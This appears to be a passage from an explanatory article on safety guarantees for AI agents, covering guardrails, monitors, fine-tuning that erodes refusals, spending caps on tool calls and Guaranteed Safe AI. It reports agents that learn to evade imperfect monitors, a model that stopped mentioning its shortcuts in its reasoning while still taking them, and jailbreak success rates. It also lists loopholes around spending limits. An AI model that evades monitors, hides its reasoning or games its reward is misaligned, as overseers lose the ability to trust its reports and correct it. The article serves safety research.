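| Model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the controller that had access to the true state, but a failure rate of almost one in five is far from a guarantee. It recognised only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail, so it often intervened too late. Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that could only stop the agent. It had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, whereas a real driving situation would continue.

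The guardrail has even less control when it can only give advice. In another test, ReGuard received the correct steering action and had to persuade a simulated human driver to take it. Its advice reduced the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver who responded only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent.

The method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and Pandya and colleagues say that many agent tasks don't have one. They also train each guardrail for one fixed floor, so a user who requires a different floor needs a new guardrail.

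### The gap between the score and safety

A correct token filter guarantees only that a classifier's score stays above its threshold, not that the text is harmless. A fraudulent investment offer, for example, can pass a filter for positive sentiment. BarrierSteer's classifiers have a similar weakness because they are trained on data that labels every token in an unsafe answer as unsafe, including those in a harmless opening sentence.

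More data can correct some of these errors, but training can also make the gap wider. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose reward when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. Suppose a violation earns 1 extra unit of reward, the penalty is 10, and the monitor catches a share p of violations. Breaking the rule then pays whenever

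1 − 10p > 0,

that is, when p is below 10 per cent. At first the monitor may catch 20 per cent of violations, so each costs the agent 1 unit on average. If the agent gets better at avoiding detection and p falls to 5 per cent, each violation earns it half a unit. From then on, more training makes violations more common while the monitor's reports may look better and better.

Baum argues that separate training in safe behaviour may not be enough, because an agent that can tell this training from ordinary tasks may follow the rules only during the training. A better monitor helps, but Baum expects developers and agents to keep overtaking each other.

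Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty changed that reasoning more than the model's behaviour. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

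*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from the model's safety report. During the run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same amount, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the ones the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. A developer whose safety floor was based on how rarely the reasoning mentions shortcuts would have seen steady improvement while the behaviour got worse.

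Testers can reduce the gap by examining how a model behaves under attack. The security company Gray Swan publishes results of such tests on released models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 5.7 per cent of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts on Gemini and in 50 on GPT-6.2. These rates are averages over the attacks that Gray Swan tried, and a new kind of attack may succeed more often.

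### How fine-tuning erodes refusals

Even an accurate measurement applies only to the weights tested. Many developers let customers fine-tune a language model, or train it further, on their own data. The training objective usually rewards imitating that data and has no term for refusing dangerous requests, so nothing keeps the weights in the region where the model meets the safety floor.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data sets also weakened refusals, though less.

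Researchers later found that narrow training can have wider effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original gave none. The Qwen model in Scrivens's 2026 experiment also failed many of its longer safety checks during fine-tuning.

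A filter that reads the finished text keeps working after fine-tuning, because its score doesn't depend on the language model's weights. But BarrierSteer learns to recognize unsafe hidden states in one version of a model, and fine-tuning can change what those states represent. A developer would have to test the barriers again after every update and probably retrain them.

Keeping every update inside a certified weight region would prevent the erosion, but none of the methods covered here certifies a full frontier model (one of the most capable available). The certified regions for text covered only one layer on top of a fixed language model, and Scrivens's test on Qwen used estimated constants instead of proven ones. BarrierSteer's largest model had about 9 billion parameters, and Tran and colleagues leave frontier models to future work. Even tight bounds on a frontier model would apply only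 to a classifier's score.

### Numeric limits on tool calls

A developer can guarantee some floors exactly by setting them where an agent's output becomes an action. Suppose an agent may spend at most $50. A payment service keeps a running total s and receives a request for an amount a, which can't be negative. It makes the payment only if

s + a ≤ 50,

and otherwise refuses and leaves s unchanged. If the total starts at or below $50, it stays there after every request. This holds for any language model with any weights, and for any prompt an attacker writes.

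The proof is this easy because the total changes by simple addition, which leaves no modelling error, and because refusing is always possible and never increases the total. Every state within the limit is therefore in the viability kernel.

A $50 cap at the payment service would have blocked the $118.98 checkout without any learning or simulation. The shopper would then have received nothing, so it makes sense to combine the cap with a guardrail like ReGuard, which can trim the cart. If the guardrail fails, the cap still blocks the overspend.

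In practice the guarantee depends on what the total includes:

- A limit on each payment is not a limit on the total. An agent that may spend $50 per call can spend $50,000 in 1,000 calls.
- Two requests for $40 can both pass if the service checks them at the same moment, before either changes the total. The service has to reserve the money as part of the check.
- If a payment goes through but its confirmation gets lost, the service must keep counting it.
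- A $10 monthly subscription costs $120 in a year, so the service has to reserve the full commitment or forbid subscriptions.
- Ten agents with separate $50 limits can spend $500 between them.

The agent must also have no other way to pay, such as a card number saved in a browser. As with any safety filter, the check has to run where the agent cannot change it.

An agent may have several limits at once, for example on the amount it pays, the number of messages it sends and the number of files it changes. A filter can replace a forbidden request with the nearest permitted one, as HardNet does with a network's output. A separate program should check the corrected request against every limit before the agent acts, so that a bug in the correction can only cause a refusal. But the nearest permitted request is not always sensible. If an agent tries to pay a $60 invoice and the filter reduces the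 payment to $50, the user still owes $10 and may not know it.

The guarantee is harder to make when something other than the agent affects the quantity. Suppose the floor is a bank balance of at least $500, the balance is $1,500, and rent of up to $900 is due. The agent can safely spend only $100. If the filter doesn't account for the rent, it will let the agent spend $1,000, and the rent will then take the balance below the floor. With a balance of $1,300, the rent could take the balance below the floor even if the agent spends nothing.

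A spending cap does not prevent harms that require little or no spending. An agent can delete a database, publish a password or send an insulting message for free, and it can send $49 to a fraudster without breaking a $50 limit. A developer can add limits for some of these actions, such as allowing no deletions at all, but other harms depend on what a message means. A limit of one email a day is easy to enforce, but whether that email reveals a secret depends on its contents and on what the recipient already knows.

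### Guaranteed Safe AI

To extend exact guarantees to such harms, a developer would need a model of how an agent's actions affect the world. Dalrymple and colleagues made such a model central to their 2024 proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically what each action can lead to, including what the developer is uncertain about. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that a system meets the specification in that world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

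The language model can propose a plan or a small program, and the verifier examines that proposal, so no one has to understand or certify the whole model. The proposal runs only if there is a proof that it meets the specification. In the spending example, the world model is the rule that total spending is the sum of the payments, the specification is the $50 limit, and the verifier is a single comparison.

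Critics doubt that the same design can work where the world model has to include biology or human behaviour. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that nobody can describe these systems accurately enough for strong guarantees. Even with a perfect set of rules, a developer would need detailed data about the present state of the world. To prove that a molecule is harmless, for example, the developer would need a reliable model of how it acts in every kind of human body.

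Defenders can answer that a world model does not need to be precise to be cautious, as with the lower bound on the aircraft's acceleration. A system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe backup when they disagree. This answer is convincing when uncertainty has a known limit and a safe backup exists. It is weaker for an open-ended assistant, because a cautious model may have to treat almost any answer as potentially harmful and so permit nothing useful.

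Writing the specification is a separate problem. The same list of dangerous household chemicals can help a parent store them safely or help a poisoner choose one. No rule about the text alone can distinguish the two cases, so the specification would have to refer to the reader's intentions, which the system can't observe.

Optimisation makes errors in the world model more dangerous. If an agent searches thousands of plans for the most rewarding one that the verifier accepts, it may favour plans whose risks the model leaves out. Baum describes this problem for monitors. A correct proof doesn't prevent it, because the calculation omits those risks.

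Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme, which it launched in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. Writing proofs is less of an obstacle than it was then, because AI systems can now write difficult proofs that a computer checks. They can also help draft world models and specifications, but checking those against reality still takes measurements and human judgement. The approach is most practical for narrow tasks with well-understood dynamics, such as controlling a machine or managing a warehouse. No one has built the world model that a general-purpose assistant would need, which would have to cover its users and everyone they might affect.
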